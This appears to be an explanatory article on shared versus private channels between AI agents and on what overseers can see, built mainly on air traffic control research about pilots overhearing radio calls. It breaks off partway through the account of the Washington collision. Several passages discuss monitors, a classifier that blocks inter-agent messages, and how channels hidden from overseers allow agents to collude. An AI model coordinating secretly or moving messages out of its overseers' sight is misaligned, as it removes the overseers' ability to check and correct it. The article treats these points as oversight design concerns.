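# Shared or private channels for messages between AI agents under human oversight

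## What shared and private channels are, and who can read them

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor and sending messages. Agents working as a team can message each other over shared channels or private links. Every agent in the team, or every subscriber, can read each message on a shared channel. A private link joins two agents, and the other agents cannot read its messages. Whoever sets up the team chooses a channel for each kind of message, and the choice affects how well the agents coordinate and how much the people responsible for them can see.

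Suppose a company's invoicing program charges the wrong tax on some orders, and a developer assigns three agents to fix it. The lead agent divides the work between the other two. The fixer looks for the fault in the code and corrects it, and the tester runs made-up invoices through the program. The developer is the overseer, the person or organisation answerable for the agents. The term also covers any software that reads the agents' messages on the overseer's behalf. Such software often includes a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads agents' messages or actions and raises alarms.

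Partway through, the fixer discovers that the program rounds tax on each line of an invoice rather than on the total. The tester needs to know this, because its invoices assume that tax is rounded on the total. The fixer could tell only the tester, but if it posts the finding where the lead agent can also see it, the lead may realise that the refund report has the same fault. The lead would then be overhearing, which means learning something useful from a message addressed to someone else. However, every message an agent reads takes up room in its context, the text a model works from when it produces its next step. Context is limited, and developers pay for it by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word.

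### Four questions about one message

The words "public" and "private" conflate four questions: whom the sender addresses, who may read the message, who actually reads and understands it, and what remains of it afterwards.

A message can easily be readable by someone it wasn't addressed to. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a testbed for studying attacks on teams of agents. Senders choose whether each message goes to one agent, a group or everybody, and the testbed logs the transcripts so that researchers can reconstruct events later. On such a system, the lead agent can't read the fixer's note to the tester, but anyone with access to the log can. Who can read a message also depends on how it is carried. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, lets separate sessions write to each other. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, messages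 between two sessions on one computer never pass through the company's servers, while messages to a session on another computer do.

Being allowed to read a message does not guarantee understanding it. AI Engineer's *Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for developers, distinguishes three events that people tend to group together as "sent": dispatch, when the request goes out; receipt, when it reaches the recipient; and acceptance, when the recipient takes on the work. Even after accepting the work, the tester may have misunderstood what the fixer meant by "rounding fixed".

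Sometimes the addressee does not read the message. A Claude Code agent that has to plan before acting sends its plan to the lead agent for approval. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the software now approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. In February 2026, when the feature was new, the lead did make the decision. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) described agents revising and resubmitting plans that the lead had rejected. An overseer who saw only a plan followed by an approval could easily assume that the lead had checked it. People may also read only part of a message. When one arrives from another session, Claude Code shows the person a single line, which they can expand, while the receiving agent reads the whole text.

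According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, a guide to the files that Claude Code leaves on disk, the software stores transcripts in unencrypted plain text and deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes the period. A message that only one agent received can therefore stay readable on the developer's disk for a month. An overseer's copy is a readable record of this kind, kept for the overseer regardless of who the message was addressed to.

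### The four cases

Someone choosing a channel mainly needs to know whether the other agents can read it and whether the overseer can. There are four possible combinations, and the invoicing team could end up with any of them.

| | The overseer can read it | The overseer cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents can read it | The fixer posts the rounding rule on a board that the whole team and the developer can open. | The agents keep common notes on a rented server, and the developer has no login. |
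| Other agents cannot read it | The fixer writes to the tester alone, and the software saves a copy for the developer. | The fixer and the tester exchange encrypted messages, and nobody keeps a readable copy. |

In the bottom-left case, a message is kept from the other agents but not from the overseer. The word "private" tends to obscure this option, though there can be good reason to use it. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of business software that serves several customers, where only the agents working for the same customer should share certain messages.

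If all the agents can read a set of notes but the overseer cannot, the cause is more likely to be neglect than design, because someone has to remember to give the overseer a login. Channels hidden from both the overseer and some of the agents deserve the most suspicion because they leave the most room for collusion, in which agents secretly coordinate toward a goal that the overseer or the rest of the group would reject.

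Encrypting a link does not by itself put it in that last case. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of how agents built on language models communicate, describes the Agent Network Protocol, a set of rules that lets agents from different organisations find and message each other over open networks. The protocol offers end-to-end encryption, so only the two ends can decipher a message, but either end can still save the deciphered text for its own overseer. Assessing any encrypted link, including those in OpenAI's products, therefore requires establishing who ends up with a readable copy.

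### How the messages travel

A direct message goes to one named recipient. When the fixer messages the tester, the software puts the message in the tester's inbox and adds it to the tester's context at the next pause in its work. Between Claude Code sessions, that pause comes between tool calls, so the message does not interrupt a test that is already running. If the receiving session is idle, the message starts it working. The lead agent does not learn of the message unless the fixer or the tester reports it.

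In a broadcast, the sender writes once and the software delivers the text to every agent. *AgentGroupChat-V2* (2025) presents a system for teams of agents that handles broadcasts and direct messages in a single procedure. If the target is the whole group, the agent writes one message and the procedure ends. If the target is one agent, the two take turns writing until they reach a set limit or the recipient closes the exchange.

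Group chats add a list of members and a common history. Everything a member writes, including replies, goes into the history, where the other members read it. How shared the channel is depends on who is on the list, so a group chat that contains only the fixer and the tester is a private link.

With a shared board or file, an agent writes a finding to a common store without addressing it to anyone, and the other agents see it when they look. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a research team in which one agent reads academic papers and another reads industry reports. The first records the name of an important researcher, and the second sees the entry and looks into that researcher's company, with no lead agent in between. A typical failure of boards is that two agents keep answering each other's entries, using tokens without getting closer to a result,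 so Anthropic advises building in a rule for when to stop.

The shared board is much older than language models. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, names Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system developed between 1971 and 1976, as the first blackboard system, although its predecessor Hearsay-I already passed information through a common database. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a set of independent programs, each with one kind of knowledge. Some classified sounds, while others recognised words or parsed phrases. A program wrote its guess on the blackboard, for instance that a stretch of sound was either "till" or "tell", instead of sending it to another program. The new entry could then trigger a program that worked on phrases. Each program declared in advance which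 kinds of change concerned it, so the system did not have to keep rechecking every program. The blackboard held the unfinished solution and also carried the messages between programs.

Boards are still uncommon. *Beyond Self-Talk* tabulates nearly seventy systems of language-model agents and marks six as using a blackboard; direct or broadcast messages are far more common. A board doesn't have to be open to everyone. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents a system in which all communication goes through one blackboard with a public and a private space. When an agent assigned to spot contradictions finds one between two entries, it names the agents concerned. They can discuss it in the private space, and then each writes a new entry in the public one, so the rest of the team sees the outcome without reading the discussion. Nakamura and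 colleagues instead set up several blackboards, each with its own members, partly because a single board for everyone could fill the agents' contexts with irrelevant messages.

Subscription by subject is a middle option between the board and the direct message. An agent publishes a message under a subject, and software called a router delivers it to the agents that have subscribed to that subject. In Anthropic's example of a security team, one agent sorts incoming alerts, and those about networks go to one investigator while those about stolen passwords go to another. The sender doesn't need to know who the subscribers are, and a new agent can start receiving messages without changes to the others. The router is the weak point, because if it mislabels or drops a message, the system keeps running without reporting an error. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025),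 a survey, describes pools of messages in which humans as well as agents publish and subscribe. An overseer who subscribed to every subject would receive every message that the router handled correctly.

### A working example: Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code's agent teams, which Anthropic labels experimental and leaves off by default, combine private links with a shared list. To repair the invoicing program this way, the developer describes the job to one session of Claude Code. That session becomes the lead agent and starts the fixer and the tester as separate sessions, each with its own context. Both receive the project's standing instructions and a starting prompt from the lead, but not the lead's earlier conversation with the developer.

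Each agent has a mailbox file on the developer's computer. When the fixer writes to the tester, Claude Code adds the message to the tester's file and reports it as sent only if that step succeeds. It then delivers the message automatically, with a notice that the text came from another session and not from the developer, so the fixer cannot approve anything in the developer's name. In the product's auto mode, a classifier also monitors the link between the agents. It reviews each message before delivery and can block it as well as flag it.

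The task list is the shared part. It shows each task as pending, in progress or completed, and an agent that finishes one task can claim the next. If testing depends on the repair, no agent can claim the testing task until the repair is complete. A file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task at the same time.

The developer can select any agent in a panel, open its transcript and write to it directly, or give each agent its own pane and watch them all at once. All the agents and the overseer can read the task list. A mailbox message goes only to its recipient, but the overseer can read it too. Because the mailboxes are ordinary files, an agent with wide permission to read the disk could probably open another agent's mailbox.

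Agent teams in Claude Code can no longer broadcast messages. alexop.dev's *Claude Code Agent Teams*, a developer's account of an earlier version, lists a message type that reached all teammates at once. Anthropic's current instruction for reaching everyone is to "send one message per recipient". An agent with news for the whole team therefore has to message each teammate separately, and any teammate it leaves out will not receive the news.

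When the session ends, Claude Code deletes the team's configuration directory and keeps the task list. The mailbox files are in the same team folder as the configuration, so Claude Code almost certainly deletes them too, although Anthropic does not mention them by name. The text of the messages should survive, because agents send messages with a tool and Claude Code records whatever passes through a tool in a transcript. A developer who relies on those transcripts as the overseer's copy has to check two settings, because one can cut the 30-day retention period to a single day and another stops Claude Code from writing transcripts.

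### The same choice on the radio

Air traffic control has moved some messages from a shared channel to a private one. On a party line, a voice radio frequency that a controller shares with many aircraft, each crew hears what the controller tells the others. Datalink instead sends some of those instructions as text messages between the controller and one aircraft, so other crews do not receive them. The controller, whose role resembles a lead agent's as much as an overseer's, can read the messages either way. The change let researchers ask how much pilots had been learning from calls meant for others, and how much their situation awareness (knowing what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next) had depended on those calls.

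## What pilots learned by overhearing the radio

In the early 1990s, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prepared to introduce datalink, the FAA and NASA paid for a series of studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how much pilots relied on overhearing the radio. These studies are the best direct evidence of what team members lose when private links replace a shared channel.

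Pilots on a party line hear a lot that does not concern them. Midkiff and Hansman (1992), in *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements*, recorded the radio during 20 arrivals at Chicago. An arriving crew could hear some 87 exchanges between controllers and pilots in about 20 minutes. About 90% of these contained something that might have been useful, such as the weather ahead or the order of landing. That figure is an upper limit because the researchers counted potentially useful content regardless of context. They note that only a small fraction normally matters to a particular aircraft. Pilots learn to filter out the rest, but doing so takes some of their attention, much as irrelevant messages take up an agent's context.

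### What airline pilots rated as important

Midkiff, an airline pilot and graduate student, put survey forms in the mailboxes of 1,500 American Airlines crew members based at Chicago O'Hare, and 184 returned them (12%). The form divided a flight into six phases, from taxiing out to the final approach, and listed what a pilot might overhear in each. Pilots rated each item from 1 to 5 on its importance (trivial to critical), availability (non-existent to commonplace) and accuracy (unreliable to reliable).

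Pilots rated almost all of the 44 items as important, and only a handful averaged below the midpoint of 3. Windshear on final approach, a sudden change of wind that can make an aircraft lose speed close to the ground, scored highest at 4.87. It was followed by another aircraft still on the landing runway (4.81), an aircraft crossing the runway while the pilot waits to take off (4.65), poor braking on a wet or icy runway (4.63), and other crews abandoning their landings because of the weather (4.61). All five concern the runway or the approach to it. A runway collision at Los Angeles in February 1991, while the survey was under way, may have raised the scores for traffic on the runway.

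Pilots also valued the urgency in a controller's tone, which they rated 4.22 and considered one of the more reliable cues. They were less sure that listening in would help them catch a controller's mistake. On average, they rated information about such mistakes 3.9 for importance but only 3.1 for accuracy, the lowest accuracy rating of any group of items.

Midkiff and Hansman also asked what mix of voice and datalink the pilots would support, on a scale from 1 (datalink only) to 5 (voice only). The average was 3.03, almost exactly an even mix. It fell to 2.71, slightly closer to datalink only, under the assumption that datalink would also give them the critical information they had been overhearing.

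### Nine events in a simulator

A pilot can rate a warning as critical and still not hear it when it comes. Midkiff and Hansman tested how crews responded to overheard radio calls in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Seven two-pilot crews from the same airline took part, and the pilots averaged about 9,000 hours of flying. After half a day's training, each crew flew three legs between Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento.

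One person played the controllers and another played the pilots of the surrounding aircraft, both using devices that disguised their voices. They read from a script containing nine events, chosen mostly from items with high survey scores. In each event, the crew could learn something useful from calls between the controller and other aircraft. The researchers then searched the video, cockpit conversation, switch positions and flight path for signs that the crew had noticed this information. They counted a crew as having acted if what it overheard led it to change the flight path or an aircraft system, or to question the controller.

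The table gives the number of crews in each category and each item's importance rank from the survey. One crew missed a leg and a script error spoiled another run, so three of the rows each add up to six crews.

| What the crew could overhear | Survey rank | Did not notice | Noticed, did not act | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ahead losing speed to windshear on final approach | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
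| An aircraft slow to leave the runway on which the crew was about to land | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| An aircraft receiving permission to cross the runway during the crew's takeoff | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Turbulence ahead at the crew's altitude | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A light aircraft heading for the area where the crew was circling | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| A crossing aircraft that could not see the crew's aircraft as it climbed | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
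| Long delays for aircraft circling below the crew | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| An aircraft not answering an order to give way at a taxiway | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The controller turning the aircraft ahead and behind towards the runway, but not the crew's own | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Overhearing was most useful for the delays. Each crew was in a holding pattern because of a blocked runway at San Francisco, and the controller had told it to expect to continue in 30 minutes. The crew then heard two aircraft below receive a new estimate of an hour and a half. Its own estimate hadn't changed, but a delay that long would have left it short of fuel. Six of the seven crews decided to divert before their company told them to, most of them immediately after hearing the new times. The lead agent in the invoicing team would draw the same kind of inference about the refund report. The crews also had another clue, a scripted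 airport announcement that San Francisco was closed with no known time of reopening.

All six crews that heard about the windshear prepared for it. They adjusted their approach speed and discussed abandoning the landing, and many went over the escape manoeuvre. However, some of this preparation may have been a response to the tower rather than to overheard reports. In the script, after the other pilots' reports, the tower tells the crew directly that two aircraft ahead have each lost 15 knots.

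No crew noticed the aircraft crossing the runway. The tower cleared each crew for takeoff in poor visibility and, shortly after the takeoff roll began, cleared another aircraft to cross further down. The pilots were busy setting takeoff power and confirmed in interviews afterwards that they had missed the call. Five of the seven crews also missed the light aircraft, which came on the frequency while they were checking their fuel and considering where to divert. The other two seem to have been alerted by the controller's warning that the aircraft would enter the holding area.

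Survey rank was therefore a poor guide to what crews did. Among the items that went into the simulator, traffic on the landing runway ranked second and traffic crossing the takeoff runway third, but no crew acted on either. Midkiff and Hansman conclude that the three items with the highest survey scores all led to action, but this is true only of their ranking of broad groups, where the top three were weather, holding delays and turbulence reports, in that order. Those groups average ratings from several phases of flight and leave out the runway items.

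Despite the mismatch, the information was as important as the pilots had said, because a crew that heard about the crossing aircraft might have avoided a collision. But the pilots' ratings could not show how small the chance was of hearing it during a takeoff.

### Why crews missed some calls and did not act on others

Midkiff and Hansman attribute the results to workload, available time, and whether a matter was strategic or tactical. Crews used overheard information well when they were planning ahead and had time to think, as with the delays and the turbulence, but took in little when they were busy and the matter was immediate.

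The explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not isolate these causes. Each event came at a fixed point in the flight, so no crew heard the same call under different workloads. The calls also differed in subject. The three events that most often led to action concerned weather or delays, while the other six concerned traffic. With only six or seven crews per event, one crew could noticeably change the proportions. The result for the crossing aircraft is the hardest to dismiss, since all six crews missed the aircraft.

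Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff (1995) conclude in *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* that the party line is "not a good transmission modality for important information". They mean that nobody should count on a busy crew to notice a vital message in calls to others. The same caution applies to a team of agents, so if a testing agent has to stop work at once, the sender should address the message to that agent, even on a channel the whole team can read.

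In several events, crews heard the call but only looked out of the window or prepared themselves. All seven crews knew that an aircraft was slow to leave the runway ahead, and most discussed having to abandon the landing and climb away (a "go-around"), but all of them waited for the tower to order it. They may have had less time to decide than the researchers intended. Under the script, the tower was to order a go-around if a crew had not begun one by 200 feet, but in five of the six runs with published timings the order came at 285 feet or higher.

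The missed turn is a clearer case of deference. The controller turned the aircraft ahead towards the runway, then the one behind, but left the crew flying straight on. Five of the six crews knew that they were in a line of arrivals, but none spotted the missing instruction or asked about it. Midkiff and Hansman point out that keeping aircraft apart is the controller's job and pilots often receive instructions that look odd from the cockpit. Pilots assume that the controller can see more than they can and are reluctant to suggest a mistake. Being wrong is also more dangerous with traffic than with weather. A crew that wants to fly around turbulence needs the controller's approval, so an unnecessary request does little harm, whereas an unnecessary swerve away from traffic could cause a conflict with another aircraft. Hansman and colleagues add that the simulator had no traffic display where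 the pilots could have checked their suspicions.

For the same reasons, an overseer should not assume that agents on a shared channel will correct one another. An agent may notice that an instruction looks wrong but assume the lead agent knows better. It is more likely to speak up if asking a question takes little effort and does not commit it to anything.

Crews who noticed the aircraft on the runway but did not act may still have benefited. Midkiff and Hansman compared six voice runs of the blocked landing with six in which the order to go around arrived by datalink and the crew had not overheard the aircraft on the runway. On average, the voice crews took 6.0 seconds from the order to the lowest point of their descent and lost 48 feet, while the datalink crews took 8.3 seconds and lost 69 feet. The experiment could not separate the effect of already knowing about the aircraft from the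 voice crews' other advantages, which were hearing the urgency in the controller's voice and not having to read anything. The times also overlapped, ranging from 4 to 9 seconds for voice and from 5 to 11 for datalink. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent groups, the difference in time is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Differences between pilots and phases of flight

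The first survey covered one airline at one airport. Pritchett (1994) repeated it on a larger scale in *Variations in Party Line Information Requirements for Flight Crew Situation Awareness*, sending 4,375 forms across the continental United States and receiving 710 that were complete enough to use. Of these, 242 came from general aviation pilots (who range from people flying for pleasure to charter pilots), 230 from major airline pilots, 124 from military pilots and 114 from commuter airline pilots. Response rates ranged from about 11% for commuter pilots to 29% for major airline pilots, so people with strong views on the subject may again be overrepresented.

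The larger group agreed with the O'Hare pilots on the main points. They gave 42% of their importance ratings the top score of 5 and 28% a 4. This time, an aircraft on the landing runway ranked first (4.83) and windshear second (4.76). When Pritchett asked what the "big picture" meant to them, pilots mentioned other traffic most often and weather next. Pritchett and Hansman's *Preliminary Analysis of Pilot Ratings of "Party Line" Information Importance* reports that more than half of the military and general aviation pilots named the position of other aircraft.

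Pilots rated overheard information most important near the airport. On final approach, most ratings were 5s, compared with about 30% in cruise. Pritchett warns that the form may have exaggerated this difference because it listed some critical items, such as windshear, only under certain phases. But individual items that pilots rated in every phase show the same pattern. The order of the aircraft ahead and behind averaged 3.52 in cruise and 4.16 in the busy area around the airport. Wind at ground level averaged 2.54 in cruise, but 62% of pilots called it critical on final approach.

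Reports of turbulence and of winds at altitude, by contrast, scored highest in cruise, when an aircraft may spend hours at one height and the crew can ask for a better one. A majority of pilots rated thunderstorms as critical in every phase of flight. The value of overhearing a message therefore depended on both the message and what the listener was about to do.

Pilots' ratings of overheard information also depended on the kind of flying they did. General aviation pilots rated it as highly in cruise as near the airport, unlike the three other groups. They tend to fly smaller aircraft at lower altitudes, where icing and poor visibility are more of a threat, and they rated information about both higher than any other group did. Major airline pilots cared more about turbulence and braking, and commuter pilots about traffic at airports without a control tower. Pritchett and Hansman at first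 found large differences by experience as well, but 87% of the pilots with under 1,000 hours were in general aviation. Within each group, Hansman and colleagues found no difference between experienced and inexperienced pilots. The form also asked for the pilot's region, but Pritchett found that most such characteristics followed the type of flying and added no further information.

Pilots' ratings averaged 3.64 for availability, 3.81 for accuracy and 3.97 for importance. Across the items, the availability and accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.95. Information that pilots hear often may be more accurate, but Pritchett suggests that pilots may have merged the two questions into one vague impression of quality. Pilots considered two items important but hard to get from the radio, controllers' mistakes and traffic around airports without a tower, and keeping everyone on a shared frequency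 does little for information that is seldom transmitted on it.

Moving some users to private links also affects those who stay on the shared channel. Hansman and colleagues observe that when an aircraft switches to datalink, crews still using voice can no longer hear what the controller tells it. Those crews lose information without gaining the benefits of text. A team of agents could have the same problem if two members moved their discussion from the common board to a direct link. The remaining agents would see fewer entries and might not know that anything was missing.

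### Supplying the lost information another way

Midkiff and Hansman describe two early attempts by datalink designers to give pilots only the useful part of the party line. One put nearby traffic on a cockpit display, and the other sent each text message to every aircraft within a certain distance. Both increased the crew's workload, because pilots had to look down and sort through the material for whatever applied to them. The shared text messages therefore had the same main drawback as the party line, and pilots had to read them instead of listening.

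Hodgetts, Farmer and colleagues (2005), in *The effects of party line communication on flight task performance*, called the evidence that overhearing improves awareness anecdotal and suggested that monitoring background speech might add to workload. "Anecdotal" is too harsh for the evidence on holding delays and turbulence, where the researchers at Ames saw crews change what they were doing. It is a fairer description of the surveys, which recorded only what pilots believed.

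Boehm-Davis, Gee, Baker and Medina-Mora (2010) found that some overheard information mattered to pilots' situation awareness, but that text messages containing that information might make up for no longer overhearing it. *Data Communications Human Factors Task 2* (Baker, DiMare and Boehm-Davis, 2013) lists the 2010 experiment among several in which datalink increased pilots' workload. Other experiments found no change, and the disagreement is hard to resolve because the displays, procedures and phases of flight differed so much between experiments.

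A follow-up in 2012 tested the remedy more directly. Each two-pilot crew flew two 40-minute flights on a simple desktop simulator. On one flight, the crew spoke to the controller by radio and could overhear other aircraft. On the other, it communicated with the controller only by text and received additional messages about events affecting the flight. The researchers could therefore compare each crew's two flights.

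The researchers measured awareness by interrupting the pilots with questions about their situation. Baker and colleagues explain that the pilot is first asked whether they are ready for a question. A slow reply indicates a high workload, and the speed and accuracy of the answer to the question itself indicate how well the pilot knows what is going on. The pilots also rated their own workload after each flight on a standard NASA questionnaire, and a former airline pilot watched how they planned, made decisions and responded to events.

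The researchers found no significant difference between voice and text in workload or situation awareness. Crews using text showed slightly more awareness, discussion and action in response to the events, but this difference was not significant either. These crews also asked the controller for information less often.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace a shared channel with private links and well-chosen extra messages, but the evidence is weaker than it may appear. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The comparison also had no flights with text alone, so we can't tell whether the extra messages made up for the loss of the party line or the crews needed little from it on those flights.

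The experimenters had written the events, so they also knew in advance what each crew would need to hear, which the people running a working system would not. In the San Francisco holding pattern, someone would have had to realise that a delay for two aircraft at lower altitudes could leave a third short of fuel, and then send that crew a message. Crews on the party line worked this out for themselves. A lead agent that forwards selected findings to its team faces the same difficulty, since it can only forward what it recognises as relevant to someone else's task.

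Cockpits have also changed since the older studies. Only 33 of the 184 pilots in the first survey were qualified on electronic flight displays, and the simulator at Ames could not show weather radar. Better displays can now supply some of the information those pilots had to overhear. The crews at Ames had half a day to get used to the simulator and its text messages, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how crews with years of datalink experience behave.

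## What changed when controllers began to send text

Airline crews and controllers have used datalink for years, but it has not replaced the radio. In the United States, controllers send text mostly to aircraft at the gate or at high altitude, and they still speak to pilots when a delay of a few seconds could matter.

### How a text instruction reaches the cockpit

A departure clearance gives a crew its route and first altitude. Ground software drafts the clearance from the airline's flight plan, and a controller checks it, edits it if necessary and approves it. The Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025), a manual for airlines and pilots, explains that the software then sends the clearance to the aircraft and a copy to the airline's dispatchers.

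In the cockpit, a tone sounds and an indicator shows that a message is waiting. If the message changes the route, a pilot can press "load" to copy the new route into the flight computer, which checks the route's format and whether it fits the navigation database. The crew reviews the result and accepts or rejects the clearance. If the crew needs more time, it can answer "standby", but it must still send the controller a final answer. The crew can reopen earlier messages from a log.

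Pilots still have to check a route after loading it. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), a bulletin from the FAA's datalink contractor, warns that some flight computers pick the wrong point on the map when two points share a name. About a quarter of datalink problems occur because crews don't respond to certain messages, and the controller then has to call them by radio. Some Airbus cockpits display "reminder" and "no ATC reply" when a pilot's request has been unanswered for seven and a half minutes. Some pilots have mistaken this for permission and changed their flight path.

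The table shows how US controllers divide their messages between text and voice.

| Stage of flight | By text | By voice |
|---|---|---|
| At the gate | Departure clearance and changes to it | Questions, and crews without datalink |
| Taxi and takeoff | Some late changes of route | Movements on the ground, permission to take off |
| Between airports, mostly above 16,000 feet | Routine changes of altitude, route, speed and radio frequency | Urgent requests and anything unclear |
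| Approach and landing | Nothing | Everything |

According to the NextGen Advisory Committee's *NAC Data Comm* (2024), by December 2024 datalink was available at 65 airports and running around the clock at 17 of the 20 centres that handle aircraft between airports. In October, 41% of airline flights had used it at those centres. In July 2026, however, L3Harris listed text messages from the New York and Washington centres as temporarily switched off. The FAA has no current plans to offer datalink at the facilities that guide aircraft on approach.

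European controllers also send text to aircraft between airports. Over the oceans, the alternative to text is long-range radio, and Flying's *Everything You Need to Know about Commonly Used Terms in Datalink Telecommunication* mentions static and unfamiliar accents as radio problems that text avoids.

### Less talking and fewer misheard instructions

As many as 20 or 25 aircraft may share one controller's frequency, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), so crews sometimes have to wait for a gap before they can speak. The NextGen Advisory Committee credits datalink with saving more than 13 million minutes of radio time, counting departure clearances since 2016 and messages during flights between airports since 2019. That is about 26 seconds for each of the roughly 30 million flights that the two services recorded.

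The committee's figures also include about 2.1 million prevented readback errors. In a readback, the pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can check it. The figure must be an estimate, since nobody can count errors that didn't happen, and it amounts to only about one for every 14 flights. Such errors are rare but still matter. Hansman and colleagues cite one study that found errors in fewer than 1% of readbacks, and another that found problems in passing on information in over 70% of the incident reports filed with a US safety database over five years.

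A text stays on the screen, so the crew does not have to remember it. The National Research Council cites an analysis suggesting that datalink could reduce or eliminate about 45% of errors in communication between the ground and the air. However, people can see what they expect to see in a text, and a pilot may accept a message without thinking through what it requires.

Datalink also saves time on the ground. RTCA (2017), an aviation standards body, reported a joint analysis by the FAA and the industry. Flights that received a new route by text spent less time taxiing out than those that received it by voice. The saving varied between airports, partly because some can reorder their departures more easily than others. This is better evidence than the early efficiency estimates, which compared simulated datalink traffic with live radio traffic handled by different controllers.

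### When two people transmit at once

A shared frequency can also lose messages. If two people transmit at the same time, one or both calls may arrive garbled or not at all. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), points out that controllers have no system to alert them when two calls overlap, so a sender may wrongly assume that a message got through.

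After a petition in 1984, the FAA issued standards for two kinds of protective equipment. Radio makers widely adopted the kind that stops a stuck microphone from blocking a frequency. Only one manufacturer obtained approval for the kind that deals with simultaneous calls. The FAA announced in 2012 that it intended to cancel that standard, then reversed that decision in July 2025, citing the Washington collision.

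When a shared radio frequency is blocked, controllers can broadcast a text by datalink to help clear it. *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, a reference article, lists a service that sends every datalink-equipped aircraft on the frequency the same message, asking the crews to check their radios.

### What controllers gain and lose

Text exchanges are slower than voice exchanges. *Data-Linked Pilot Reply Time on Controller Workload and Communication* (Prinzo, 2001) reviews simulations in which an exchange with an aircraft between airports took 19 to 21 seconds by datalink and 8 to 10 seconds by voice. An FAA study in 1996 covered 9,036 datalink messages near airports. About 74% of the exchanges took between 10 and 16 seconds. Fewer than 250 took under 10 seconds, and a few took more than 200 seconds.

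Prinzo tested whether slow replies made controllers' work harder. Eight controllers handled the same simulated arrivals twice, using both voice and datalink. In one run, every simulated pilot replied immediately, and in the other, some datalink replies came about 11 seconds late. Controllers tended to report a higher workload with the delays, but the difference was not statistically significant.

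Sending a text took the controllers nearly two seconds longer than sending a comparable spoken message, but the texts were more accurate. Some controllers took advantage of text by composing a message to one aircraft in advance, speaking to another, and sending the message when the first aircraft reached the right point.

Kerns reviewed simulations in *Data Link Communication Between Controllers and Pilots* and concluded that voice and datalink together work better than either alone. The effect on workload is less clear. In 1991, Kerns found that nearly all studies showed no significant change, although some of the effort moved from speaking and listening to typing and reading. But in a 1998 experiment by Prinzo, controllers felt more hurried and frustrated with both media than with voice alone. Controllers in Auckland who handled ocean traffic estimated that datalink had increased their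 workload by about 40%. Prinzo suggests that monitoring two channels may itself be tiring, because a controller has to wait longer for a text reply than for a spoken one before following up.

Screen design also matters. In trials by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, controllers used a mouse to choose ready-made messages from menus. The National Research Council reports that this reduced workload on several measures. The trials also raised the concern that controllers had to look away from the radar display to use datalink.

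The National Research Council points out that text cannot convey the urgency in a pilot's or controller's voice. Pilots may also ask fewer follow-up questions by text, and other crews lose the chance to notice a controller's mistake. The council knew of no simulation in which losing the party line, the radio channel that crews share, had done harm, but it cites a real case in which overheard information helped prevent a mid-air collision.

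We have less evidence about controllers than about pilots. In the MIT surveys, nearly 900 pilots rated what they learned by overhearing. Prinzo's experiment had eight controllers. It measured their workload and messages, so we can't use it to estimate how often other crews catch controllers' errors.

### Austin: a crew that overheard a takeoff clearance

On 4 February 2023, a FedEx cargo aircraft came within 150 to 170 feet of a Southwest airliner that was taking off from the runway where the FedEx aircraft was about to land. Both crews were speaking to the same controller by radio. Fog hid the runway from the tower, which had no equipment for tracking aircraft on the ground.

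FedEx already had permission to land when Southwest reported that it was ready to take off. According to the NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024), the controller assumed that Southwest was waiting at the edge of the runway, but the plane was still 550 feet short of the waiting line. The controller cleared Southwest to take off first and told its crew that FedEx was three miles out.

The FedEx crew heard this clearance and became concerned about where the other aircraft was. About half a minute later, they asked the controller to confirm that they could land. The controller confirmed this and said that a Boeing 737 would depart before they arrived. The Southwest crew then stopped on the runway for 19 seconds to run up the engines, a precaution in freezing fog. They had not told the controller that they would need the time.

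When the controller asked whether Southwest was moving, the Southwest captain replied "rollin' now". FedEx was about 300 feet above the ground, and the word "now" alarmed its pilots. The FedEx first officer, whose job at that point was to watch the instruments, looked outside and saw a light and then the outline of the Southwest aircraft. The FedEx crew abandoned the landing. Their first officer radioed "Southwest abort" and, three seconds later, announced that FedEx was going around. Southwest's first officer remembered hearing both calls, but its captain heard only the second and continued the takeoff.

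Overhearing helped because it made the FedEx crew ask a question and then look out of the window. If the controller had cleared Southwest by text, FedEx would have had less reason to do either. But the crew abandoned the landing only after the first officer saw the other aircraft. The crew's question also gave the controller a chance to check where Southwest was, but the controller repeated the original assumption.

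The NTSB named that assumption as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Southwest's failure to mention the delay, the tower's lack of training for low visibility, and the FAA's failure to require ground-tracking equipment at the airport and alerts sent directly to crews. The account of what the crews heard relies partly on their later statements, because investigators had no cockpit voice recordings of the incident.

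### Washington: two crews on separate frequencies

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. One controller was handling both aircraft by voice, not datalink, using one frequency for aeroplanes and another for helicopters. Both crews could hear the controller's calls to all aircraft, but neither could hear the other's replies.

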